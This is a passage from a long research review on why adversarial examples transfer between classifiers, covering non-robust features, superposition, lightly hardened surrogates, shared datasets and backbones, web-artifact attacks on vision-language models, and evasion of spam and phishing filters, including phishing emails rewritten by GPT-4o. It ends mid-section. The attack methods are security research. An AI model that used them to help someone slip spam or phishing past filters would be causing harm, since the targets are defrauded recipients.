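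*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the relabelling result by geometry alone. In its model, ordinary images lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Training bends the boundary between categories so that it runs almost along this surface, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attack pushes a cat image down through the boundary, and the experimenter relabels it "guacamole". A new network trained on these relabelled images has to place its boundary just above them, so the original cats, which are higher still, end up on the correct side. The new network therefore recognises cats even though the downward push contains nothing typical of guacamole.

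An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) is hard to fit into this picture. The paper trained a network on altered and relabelled CIFAR-10 images, leaving out all the photographs of cats, and the network could still recognise ordinary cats. With no relabelled cats in the training set, nothing would have forced a boundary to pass just beneath the real ones. A more natural explanation is that the network learned cat signals from photographs of other classes that the attack had pushed towards "cat". The network also tended to call ordinary frogs trucks, because its frog photographs were labelled "truck" and the cats that would have taught it "frog" were missing. It had evidently learned visible signals as well as hidden ones.

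The hidden signals might be accidents of the dataset, such as a camera artefact common in one category, or small parts of meaningful shapes, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that mean little to a person in isolation. To find out, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images in which only robust features were useful. A network that had learned only artefacts should do no better than guessing.

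With random targets, the networks got 21% to 39% right on such versions of CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, which controls for leakage, they got 11% to 14% on most versions, only slightly above the 10% from guessing. The evidence was clearer on Restricted ImageNet, where the fixed rule gave 22% to 25%, against 11% from guessing. So some of the hidden signals belong to meaningful shapes, which would help explain why models share them. A network that learns to recognise dogs by any route is likely to respond to pieces of dogs, whereas an artefact may be confined to one collection of photographs.

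### Which architectures fall for the attack

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images they had made with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by a fixed rule, then measured their accuracy on the normal test set. They also took classifiers with the same five architectures, trained in the ordinary way, and measured how often changes computed on the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often.

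The agreement between the two measurements suggests that transfer has something to do with shared features. However, five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. The experiment adds evidence that the hidden signals affect models even when they are trained on the ordinary data and could use any signal in it.

Nakkiran built attacks designed not to transfer between networks. He modified the ordinary targeted attack by requiring that ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, still give the right answer. With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, his attack fooled the network it was built against 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary attack. In a freshly trained network, his attack produced the chosen answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

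He then ran the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks. The new classifier got 2.5% of the normal test right, and on 75.9% of the photographs it gave the answer that the visible shapes suggested. So many adversarial examples are pure bugs, with no hidden signal for another network to learn.

Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs. They point out that the attacks that teach a model nothing are also the ones that don't transfer, and that Nakkiran's data falls on the trend line from the five architectures. Bugs therefore can't help an attacker who lacks access to the target, but they also do little to hinder one if ordinary methods find features often enough.

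How often an attack exploits features that other models also use depends on how large a change the attacker may make. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures this by training four more copies of the attacked network and recording how far an attack on the original moves the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the attack moves that output as far as the gap between ordinary images from the two categories. A score near 0 indicates a bug, a flaw that the copies don't share. On CIFAR-10, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 was 64.3% with changes of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. An attacker limited to tiny changes will thus mostly find bugs, while one allowed larger changes will nearly always find features.

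But the copies all learned from the same training set as the original, so the score can't separate features of the whole distribution from quirks of that set. An attacker with only fresh samples from the distribution might fail more often.

The same study tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters that still work well after small changes. It cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average length of the change needed to alter data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for a network with adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues had predicted this outcome, in which removing bugs leaves a network as exposed as before to attacks on features.

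### Bugs that come from wrong labels

Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which, in his view, the data has no fragile signal, yet training still produces a fragile classifier. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust. His explanation is that the network first finds the right boundary and later distorts it to fit the mislabelled images.

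Real datasets contain such errors too. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR and identified label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. They also found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

Wrong labels, like overfitted noise, differ from sample to sample, so a surrogate trained on fresh samples would be distorted in different places from the target. An attacker with the exact training set has the same wrong labels the target was trained on and might do better, though Nakkiran's and Sanyal's experiments don't test this.

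### Filtering the features out of the data

If the data causes the vulnerability, changing the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features. For each training photograph, they recorded the output of an adversarially trained network at the layer before the final decision. They then adjusted the pixels of another photograph, chosen at random, until the layer's output nearly matched the recorded one, and gave the result the first photograph's label. Any signal the robust network did not use should then be unrelated to the label, because it came from the randomly chosen photograph.

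Ordinary training on this "robustified" set produced a classifier with good accuracy on normal photographs and considerable resistance to attack. As a control, the researchers built a set in the same way from an ordinary network, and training on it gave good accuracy but almost no resistance. Since the training method was the same, they concluded that a classifier's vulnerability depends partly on its dataset.

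This result has held up less well than the relabelling result. In the 2026 replication, the classifier trained on the robustified set classified 84.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, 42.2% under changes of 3/255 and 2.0% under changes of 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 83.2% and 61.6% correctly under the same two attacks.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found even less resistance with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. At 4/255, one such classifier was right 17.63% of the time under the usual iterative attack but only 3.52% under AutoAttack. They suggest that the way the data was constructed hides useful gradients from the weaker attack, and that the original result overstated the resistance.

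*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers another explanation, which is that networks can relearn non-robust features from a robustified dataset. Its researchers used a classifier trained on the robustified set to build a further dataset, and the images resembled those built from ordinary networks. They argue that robust features contain non-robust ones, much as Springer and colleagues suggested, so ordinary training on the robustified images can teach a network the non-robust ones again.

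This is a problem for defenders, because filtering a dataset once doesn't stop the next model from finding proxies in it. The third premise isn't weakened much, since it requires only that models rely on the same signals, and the relabelling and transfer experiments test that more directly.

### Features that help only supervised classifiers

The networks in these experiments learned from labelled examples. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They used the filtering method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They then trained networks on these versions with three label-free methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill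 in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on its internal responses. The table shows the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

| Learning method | Robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, Tiny-ImageNet |
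|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.074 |
| Masked images | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features worked about as well as robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much worse for other learning methods. They call these features shortcuts specific to a learning method. They also found that attacks transfer well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the architecture is the same.

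Whether this refutes Ilyas and colleagues depends on what "useful" should mean. If a useful feature must capture something about the image that would help any learner, most non-robust features fail. The attacker needs only a proxy that predicts the label in the training data and a target that learned from those labels. Li and colleagues' supervised results confirm that such classifiers share these features. Their objection does limit the third premise, because similar data is not enough if the target learned its internal features without labels and the attacker's surrogate learned with them. Attackers then need to know or guess how the target learned, as well as what data it learned from.

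### Patterns in a handful of examples

The signals discussed so far are spread widely through the data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how rare a misleading signal can be and still affect a network. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in a corner or a faint layer of random noise, to a few training images from one category. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of clothing pictures, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that category rose by more than a tenth.

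With the strongest noise pattern, altering only one to three training images raised the count significantly. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small, compact ones. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an engineer who checked only that would not notice. Accuracy on test images with the pattern added began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training images contained it.

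The researchers also tested naturally occurring signals, using photographs labelled by both object and setting, such as autumn or water. They removed every training photograph with a given setting, then put back a few from a single object category. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs (less than 0.02% of the training set) made the network significantly more likely to assign other objects in that setting to that category. All these experiments used images, and Yang and colleagues caution that other kinds of data may behave differently.

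This sensitivity gives an attacker with the exact training set an advantage, because a separate sample will often lack the rare patterns. Suppose a phrase appears in one legitimate message in 10,000 and never in spam. A filter trained on 500,000 legitimate messages has about 50 examples of the phrase, which may be enough to learn it if text classifiers are as sensitive as these image networks. An attacker with a separate sample of 10,000 legitimate messages would see it about once on average and could easily miss it. The filter may therefore rely on many proxies that are real features of the distribution but too rare for the attacker to find.

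Yang and colleagues found that defenders can make networks less sensitive to rare patterns, with little loss of accuracy, by adding random noise to the training inputs or penalising large weights. Neither method removed the sensitivity completely. Both work best on patterns that appear in only a few examples, so a word like "meeting", which appears in thousands of legitimate messages, would probably keep most of its weight.

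## How internal representations and shared components make models fail alike

Two networks can learn the same signals from their data but store them differently, and an attack can exploit how the signals are stored as well as the signals themselves. If similar data also leads networks to store signals in similar ways, this further supports the third premise, that the target has the weaknesses the attacker expects. Many classifiers were also trained on the same public dataset or built on the same downloaded model.

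### Features that share space

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Under a widely used hypothesis, the network represents each concept it recognises as a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call these concepts features, so a feature here is something inside the network rather than a property of the input.

A list of 512 numbers can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 categories from 512 numbers.

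To find out how strongly a feature is present, later parts of the network measure how far the activations h point in that feature's direction, v_j. Stevinson and colleagues write this readout as

v_jᵀh = a_j + the sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_jᵀv_i)

where a_j is the true strength of feature j in the input and each direction has length 1. The sum is interference. Every other feature that is present adds to the readout or subtracts from it, depending on how its direction overlaps with v_j. Interference is usually small because most features are absent from any one input. An attacker, however, can combine features that ordinary inputs never combine.

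Suppose a network stores the evidence for four categories in two numbers by giving categories 1 to 4 the directions right, up, left and down. An input has evidence of 1.0 for category 1 and 0.6 for category 2, so the network correctly answers category 1. An attacker adds evidence of 0.5 for category 3. Left is the opposite of right, so v₁ᵀv₃ is −1 and the readout for category 1 falls to 0.5. The readout for category 2 is still 0.6, so the network answers category 2, even though category 1 still has the most evidence and the attacker didn't change the evidence for category 2.

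Counting would not have revealed this attack, because evidence for category 3 doesn't predict category 2 in the data. The attack also depends on how the model arranged its features. If another training run had pointed category 3 down and category 4 left, the same change would have cut the readout for category 2 to 0.1 and left the answer correct. So an attacker who wants to exploit interference needs a surrogate model whose features are arranged like the target's.

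### When networks arrange their features alike

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Each input contained evidence for several categories, and the correct answer was the category with the most evidence, so they could recompute the true label after any change to the input. A linear network had to compress the evidence into a shorter list of numbers and then score the categories.

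They proved that the best small change for moving an input from category s to category t alters the evidence for each category i in proportion to

v_iᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where w_t is the direction along which the network reads category t. In the example with four directions, the best way to get from category 1 to category 2 raises the evidence for category 3 by as much as the evidence for category 2.

The changes that a standard gradient attack found were very close to this formula. Their cosine similarity to it was 0.97 with 6 categories stored in 2 numbers, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement mostly confirms the mathematics, because the gradient in a linear network is already nearly a multiple of the formula.

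The researchers' other tests give better evidence about whether superposition is a cause. When the network's internal list had as many numbers as there were categories, the network stored the categories at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding categories without lengthening the list steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When the researchers forced one category to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other categories did not change the network's evidence for that category.

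They then trained networks that differed only in their random starting point and tried attacks computed on one against another, using 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data:

| How evidence for the categories occurs together | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5% |
| In fixed pairs | 33% |
| In a fixed cycle, with neighbours often occurring together | 98% |

Training tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Independent data gives it no reason to prefer one arrangement to another, and each network ends up with its own. A cycle of neighbours forces nearly the same arrangement every time. (One network's arrangement may be a rotated copy of another's, but the formula depends only on the angles between directions, so the same attack works on both.)

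The networks in the 5% result had the same architecture and had learned from exactly the same distribution, yet attacks hardly transferred between them. In this setting, knowing the training distribution alone helped an attacker only when the distribution determined how a network stored its features.

### From artificial data to photographs

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the final decision. They examined the structure of attacks and the arrangement of categories in these models, but not transfer rates, so the rise from 5% to 98% applies only to the artificial data.

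An attack that made a transformer mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the categories' directions. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten categories of CIFAR-10 were represented with two numbers, and 0.16 when they were represented with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it fell from 0.61 with 20 numbers to 0.34 with 100.

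The explanation therefore works best for networks that few engineers would deploy, because they are less accurate. The transformer with two numbers in its narrow layer got 58.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, while the one with ten got 89.3%. But a network's activations can also become compressed without a narrow layer. When the researchers removed that layer and increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the activations came to occupy about 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between attacks and interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The stronger correlation doesn't by itself mean the networks were easier to fool.

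The evidence on transfer is indirect. Transformers trained from different random starting weights arranged their categories similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their patterns of overlap, and placed cats nearer to dogs than to less similar things. By the reasoning from the artificial data, attacks should transfer between such networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input.

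In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. The networks packed in more features when the features appeared more rarely, since rare features seldom interfere with each other. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to disrupt, but vulnerability dipped when a network stored its features in opposite pairs.

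In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored, and the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained ones. Superposition and robustness therefore affected each other in these small networks.

For ResNet-18 they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They also couldn't count its features, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild another network's activations from a few features at a time, and used the reconstruction error as a rough measure of superposition. The errors were lower for adversarially trained ResNet-18s.

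Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no other change that would lower the error, but the explanation based on non-robust features in the data predicts the same result. If adversarial training makes a network drop many faint signals, the network has less to store, whatever made it vulnerable. The ResNet-18 result is consistent with superposition as a cause of adversarial examples but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

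### A slightly hardened surrogate

An attacker can't choose how the target stores its features but can choose the surrogate. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon computed attacks on versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained at different strengths. They aimed to make another network give a specific wrong answer out of 1,000 possible answers, using changes of at most 16/255. The table lists each strength as the total length of the changes used in training, with 0 for an ordinary network.

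| Strength of the surrogate's adversarial training | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Very light adversarial training roughly doubled the attack's success rate against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and raised it more than eightfold against ViT, a transformer. The result for CLIP is striking because it was trained to match photographs with captions rather than sort them into ImageNet's categories.

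To see why, Springer and colleagues altered 990 photographs so that the surrogate's last internal layer responded to each as it did to one of ten very different target photographs. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely other networks' responses to the altered photographs matched those networks' responses to the targets. With the ordinary surrogate, the similarity was 0.33 in VGG-16 and 0.07 in ViT. It peaked at 0.53 and 0.21 with lightly hardened surrogates, then fell to 0.33 and 0.09 at a hardening strength of 5.

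Their explanation is that an ordinary network relies on many fragile features that only it uses, and on some that other networks use too. Light adversarial training removes the features specific to the network and keeps those useful to nearly every network. Strong adversarial training also removes many of these useful features, because they are fragile too, so an attack on the surrogate no longer changes them.

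One study concludes that ordinary networks' features do not necessarily overlap much with each other's. That conclusion is based on only one ordinary surrogate, ResNet-50, tested against twelve other networks, and its overlap with DenseNet-121 was high (0.67). *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a minimum probability that an attack transfers from surrogate to target. This minimum rises with the similarity between the two models' gradients and with the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how gradually its gradient changes as the input changes.

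*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well attacks transferred between them. Changing the architecture made networks less alike than changing the random starting point or the training settings did. An attacker with the right data but the wrong architecture is therefore at a greater disadvantage than one whose surrogate differs from the target only in its random starting point.

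### Hardened targets and ordinary targets

Hardened networks also make good surrogates for attacking each other. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) gave 36 architectures the same kind of adversarial training, with changes of up to 2/255. They computed attacks with changes of up to 16/255 on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a hardened version of each network. The table shows how many of the altered photographs the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

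| Attack computed on | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened surrogates | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected the targets against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but made them more vulnerable than ordinary targets to attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. Low accuracy on unaltered photographs may explain part of this vulnerability, since the adversarially trained convolutional networks classified only 57% to 69% of them correctly.

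Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. When they mapped which pixels influenced one network's decision about an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) provides similar evidence from a more systematic comparison of four networks on CIFAR-10, which tested whether changes that don't affect one network also don't affect another. After adversarial training, networks with different architectures agreed closely.

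*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, tested attacks at a smaller limit of 4/255. It mapped, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise the classifier's loss, lower it or do almost nothing. Maps from different hardened classifiers resembled each other, but maps from two ordinary classifiers, or from a hardened and an ordinary one, had almost nothing in common.

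Attack results followed the same pattern. A standard attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network every time but fooled three other ordinary networks only 2.8% of the time on average. Attacks made on one hardened classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. That rate is low, but hardened classifiers are difficult to fool even with access to their parameters. Attacks from another hardened classifier succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as attacks that used the target's own parameters.

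Springer and colleagues found that a slightly hardened network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, whereas the 2026 maps showed no resemblance between hardened and ordinary classifiers. The two studies mostly measured different things, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

The size of the permitted change explains much of the difference. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also tested a limit of 16/255, where an attack computed on a hardened transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. The same method applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time. All three studies therefore found that hardened surrogates work well against ordinary targets at 16/255.

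Changes of this size may simply damage the picture. This objection has some force against Awad and colleagues, who counted any loss of accuracy, but less against Springer and colleagues, because damage alone would rarely make a network give the one chosen answer out of 1,000.

The studies also differ in the strength of their adversarial training and in what they compared. Springer and colleagues found that the overlap with ordinary networks was greatest after light adversarial training and mostly gone at higher strengths. The pixel maps show a network's gradient at an unaltered photograph, where an ordinary network's own fragile features may dominate. An attack of 300 larger steps can reach shared features that barely appear in that first gradient.

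The studies do agree that attacks transfer better from hardened networks to ordinary ones than the other way. Even at 4/255, an attack on a hardened ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the opposite direction.

The third premise, that the target relies on the same signals, can therefore be true even when an attack that searches an ordinary surrogate for those signals fails. The search tends to find weaknesses specific to the surrogate instead, especially when the change must be small. Hardening the surrogate slightly makes the weaknesses it shares with the target much easier to find. Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, where an attacker can alter every pixel.

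### The same data from the same places

Unrelated companies may train on the same data, and their classifiers can then make the same mistakes. Photographs of cartons in ImageNet, for example, often contain Chinese characters, and earlier work found that networks trained on ImageNet may label a picture "carton" because it contains such characters. Anyone who downloads the dataset can discover this mistake.

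Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, looked for associations between written words or graphics and largely unrelated categories in models trained on web pictures and their captions. The models learn these associations because captions often repeat words visible in the picture and the web is full of logos and advertisements.

The researchers searched CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images, and found about 87,000 pictures that consisted of text or a graphic. They pasted each of these candidate "artifacts" onto photographs from the wrong category, using ten photographs per category, and kept the ones that most often pushed a model to the answer they wanted. Then they chose the most effective position for each. Most of the artifacts they kept had some understandable connection to the target answer. For example, brown logos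 pushed models towards "brown hair", "J^P^N" towards "Japan", and the misspelling "senors" towards "senior".

A pasted logo can mislead a model just by hiding something important, so the researchers also covered the same spot with a blank patch and counted only photographs that the model still classified correctly. Across five tasks, such as judging a person's age or recognising an aircraft, artifacts a tenth of the image's size succeeded up to 90% of the time. Text worked best and graphics without text worked worst, while combinations of the two came close to 100% in some cases.

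Artifacts chosen on one model remained up to 90% effective on others. Effectiveness dropped most on SigLIP, which learns to match images and captions with a different training objective, but many attacks still worked on it. Models trained on DataComp were only slightly harder to fool than models trained on LAION, which is less strictly filtered. DataComp's filters select for image quality and for captions that fit the image, so they don't specifically remove logos. Describing the artifact in the model's prompt lowered attack success rates by up to 15%.

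People can see these proxy features, and the attacker found candidates for them in a public collection rather than in the target's own data. This supports the second and third premises together. However, the attacker also needed a model to test the candidates on, so this isn't a data-only attack. We also can't conclude from the experiment that shared data explains all the shared failures. LLaVA, one of the models, uses CLIP to process images, so an artifact may fool both because they share a component.

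### The same downloaded parts

Engineers often start with a backbone, a large network that someone else has already trained, and add a small classifier of their own. The filters that Tang and Li attacked by padding text with innocent words were versions of BERT and GPT-2 built in roughly this way, with further training for the task.

If the engineers leave the backbone unchanged, the target computes c(b(x)), where b is the public backbone and only the final classifier c is private. Suppose an attacker alters x into x′ so that b(x′) ≈ b(z), where z is an input that the target accepts. Then c will usually give x′ the same answer as z, whatever c has learned. The attacker needs neither the target's training data nor a surrogate for c. In the terms of Demontis and colleagues, this attacker holds most of the parameters w. Springer and colleagues altered photographs in this way, but tested them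 on different networks.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* shows how much a shared component can help an attacker. It tested eight purifiers, programs that clean an image before a classifier sees it, each in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. An attack computed on the ResNet-50 alone, with changes limited to 4/255, got past the purifiers between 5.0% and 32.8% of the time. When the attacker computed the changes through a ninth purifier and the same ResNet-50, without using the target's purifier, the success rate rose to between 58.0% and 96.2%.

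Sharing a classifier with the target was not enough by itself; the attacker's purifier also had to resemble the target's. Attacks computed through a simple blurring filter and the same ResNet-50 succeeded only 7.4% of the time against one of the stronger purifiers. The researchers kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifiers, so the high success rates assume that an outside attacker knows which classifier the target uses and has a copy of it. That is plausible if the company downloaded the classifier from a public site, but much less plausible if it trained its own.

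Further training can stop models with a shared origin from failing alike. The same researchers tested four systems that answer questions about pictures, all built on one language model. One used the original CLIP as its image encoder, and the others used FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, which are versions of CLIP hardened by further training. Attacks computed on the original CLIP fooled the system that used it 35.0% of the time and the other three at most 0.6% of the time.

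The hardened versions shared new weaknesses. FARE and SimCLIP both use hardening methods that need no labels, and attacks transferred between them succeeded almost as often as attacks computed on the target itself (11.6% against 12.8% in one direction, and 11.8% against 13.8% in the other). Attacks transferred between either of them and TeCoA succeeded about half as often as attacks computed on the target. Here, having a similar hardening method mattered more than coming from the same original encoder. A company that adapts a backbone to its own mail or payments is not trying to remove the backbone's weak points, so more of them may remain than did in these encoders.

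## Spam filters

The fourth premise, that an attacker can change proxy features at acceptable cost, holds most easily for spam. Extra words cost a spammer almost nothing, and they don't have to fit the rest of the message as long as people can still read the advertisement and respond to it. Very few people need to respond. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) cites an estimate that a response rate of 0.001% could earn a spammer $25,000 from a $50 product, which implies 500 sales from 50 million messages.

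Tang and Li point out that a spam message has to get past a person as well as a filter, and that a jumble of unrelated words may make the person suspicious. The attack also fails if the spammer adds so much ordinary text that nobody notices the advertisement.

### Evidence the sender writes and evidence that others supply

The sender writes the subject, body and layout and can change them for every message, but a change can itself be evidence of spam. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers began putting stray punctuation and meaningless code inside suspicious words. People could still read the words, but simple filters could not match them. Some filters then began removing this clutter before classifying the text and counting its presence as further evidence of spam.

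Links are harder to change. A spammer can use a new web address, but it must still lead to a working page that serves the spammer, and a filter can check where it leads. Some messages don't need a link, though. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) mentions a study by Saka and colleagues of 503 phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information or money. They sorted the emails by what each asked the reader to do, including replying and making a phone call as well as clicking and downloading. A filter that relied on links would have nothing to check in an email that only asks for a call.

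Email authentication lets the receiving server check whether the domain a message claims to come from approved it. Spammers can pass this check by registering their own domain and setting it up correctly, so passing doesn't prove that a message is legitimate. But authentication ties the message to a domain whose past behaviour the mail provider can look up, and a new domain has no good record. To get one, the spammer has to behave well for a while or take over somebody else's account.

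*Effectiveness and Limitations of Statistical Spam Filters* (2009) notes that a filter on the receiving server can also combine information from many mailboxes and detect a message that arrives in a lot of them. Spammers who depend on volume can't easily avoid sending many copies, though they can reword each one.

### Six neural filters

Most laboratory studies test filters only on what the sender writes. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, for example, trained six neural filters on each of three public collections: SpamAssassin (about 9,400 emails), Enron (about 33,700) and TREC 2007 (about 75,400). Before training, the researchers removed hyperlinks, numbers and punctuation, so the filters classified emails by their words alone.

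Two of the filters were LSTMs, which process words in order, and one also had an attention layer that gives more weight to relevant words. The others were a convolutional network, a plain dense network, a transformer trained from scratch, and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT already trained on general text.

The researchers chose which words to attack by giving the ordinary LSTM one word at a time and recording how strongly it predicted spam. They then altered the highest-scoring words, up to 3% of the Enron collection, in several ways. In a separate attack, they added a sentence typical of legitimate mail. The table shows each filter's accuracy on the Enron test emails. About half of these emails were spam, so a filter that let everything through would be about 50% accurate.

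| Filter | No attack | Words made unrecognisable | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Synonyms used | Legitimate sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 65.35% | 64.43% | 96.34% | 98.43% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 80.49% | 79.88% | 97.42% | 95.86% |
| Convolutional | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.58% | 77.11% | 97.14% | unclear |
| Dense | 98.40% | 81.08% | 79.58% | 79.36% | 96.83% | 91.18% |
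| Transformer | 97.17% | 85.60% | 85.66% | 85.41% | 96.57% | 96.26% |
| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 55.38% | 81.26% | 63.67% | 93.82% | 92.20% |

(For the added sentence, the study gives the convolutional network an accuracy of 59.34%, which contradicts its own statement that all six filters resisted this attack. Two rows of its results may have changed places.)

The most damaging attacks are also the most likely to spoil the message. Inserting letters at the strength used in the table turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", and deleting the words that sell a product may defeat the email's purpose. The researchers concede that it is hard to verify whether an altered email still works as spam. Replacing words with synonyms preserves the meaning best, but it lowered the filters' scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym and stayed the same. Adding a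 sentence takes little effort and leaves the advertisement intact, and it lowered the scores of the five filters with usable figures by between 0.1 and 7.2 points.

These modest losses suggest that one innocent sentence isn't enough to defeat a filter of this kind. They are consistent with Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks, which needed a hundred words or more.

The study calls all of these attacks black-box, but the attacker could see the LSTM's scores. This makes them query attacks against the LSTM and transfer attacks against the other five filters, with a surrogate trained on exactly the same emails. The attack that used attention weights needed even more access, because it read the weights from inside a trained network. Only one test, which used emails written by a language model, required no access to any filter.

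### Machine-written mail

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, then gave them to the filters trained on Enron mail. DistilBERT classified 71.0% correctly. The other five got between 32.2% and 45.6% right, which is worse than guessing.

This is a failure on unfamiliar mail rather than evasion, since nobody adjusted the emails to mislead a filter. Each of the five weaker filters gave 75% to 90% of the emails the same label, whether they were spam or not. The study's labels for the two kinds of error contradict each other, so it isn't clear whether these filters were letting in machine-written spam or blocking machine-written legitimate mail. Only the first would help a spammer. DistilBERT probably did better because it was first trained on general text, which covers far more kinds of writing than Enron's employees produced.

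Other studies report smaller losses on average mail but high evasion rates in some tests. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) summarises one study in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT, and another in which phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard evaded detection more than 70% of the time. It also describes a BERT phishing classifier whose F1 score (which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were correct) rose from 86.2% to 91.7% after training on altered emails. These filters were trained and tested on different data, so the results can't be ranked against each other.

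Rewording a known scam is a more direct test of the fourth premise because the request to the victim stays the same. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) took phishing and legitimate emails from two public collections and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite the subjects and bodies of the phishing emails, but not the sender's details. They then tested the emails on commercial and open-source filters, including Gmail's live one, and on language models instructed to act as filters. The last column of the table estimates how many more phishing emails got through, assuming the filters treated the legitimate half of the mail as before.

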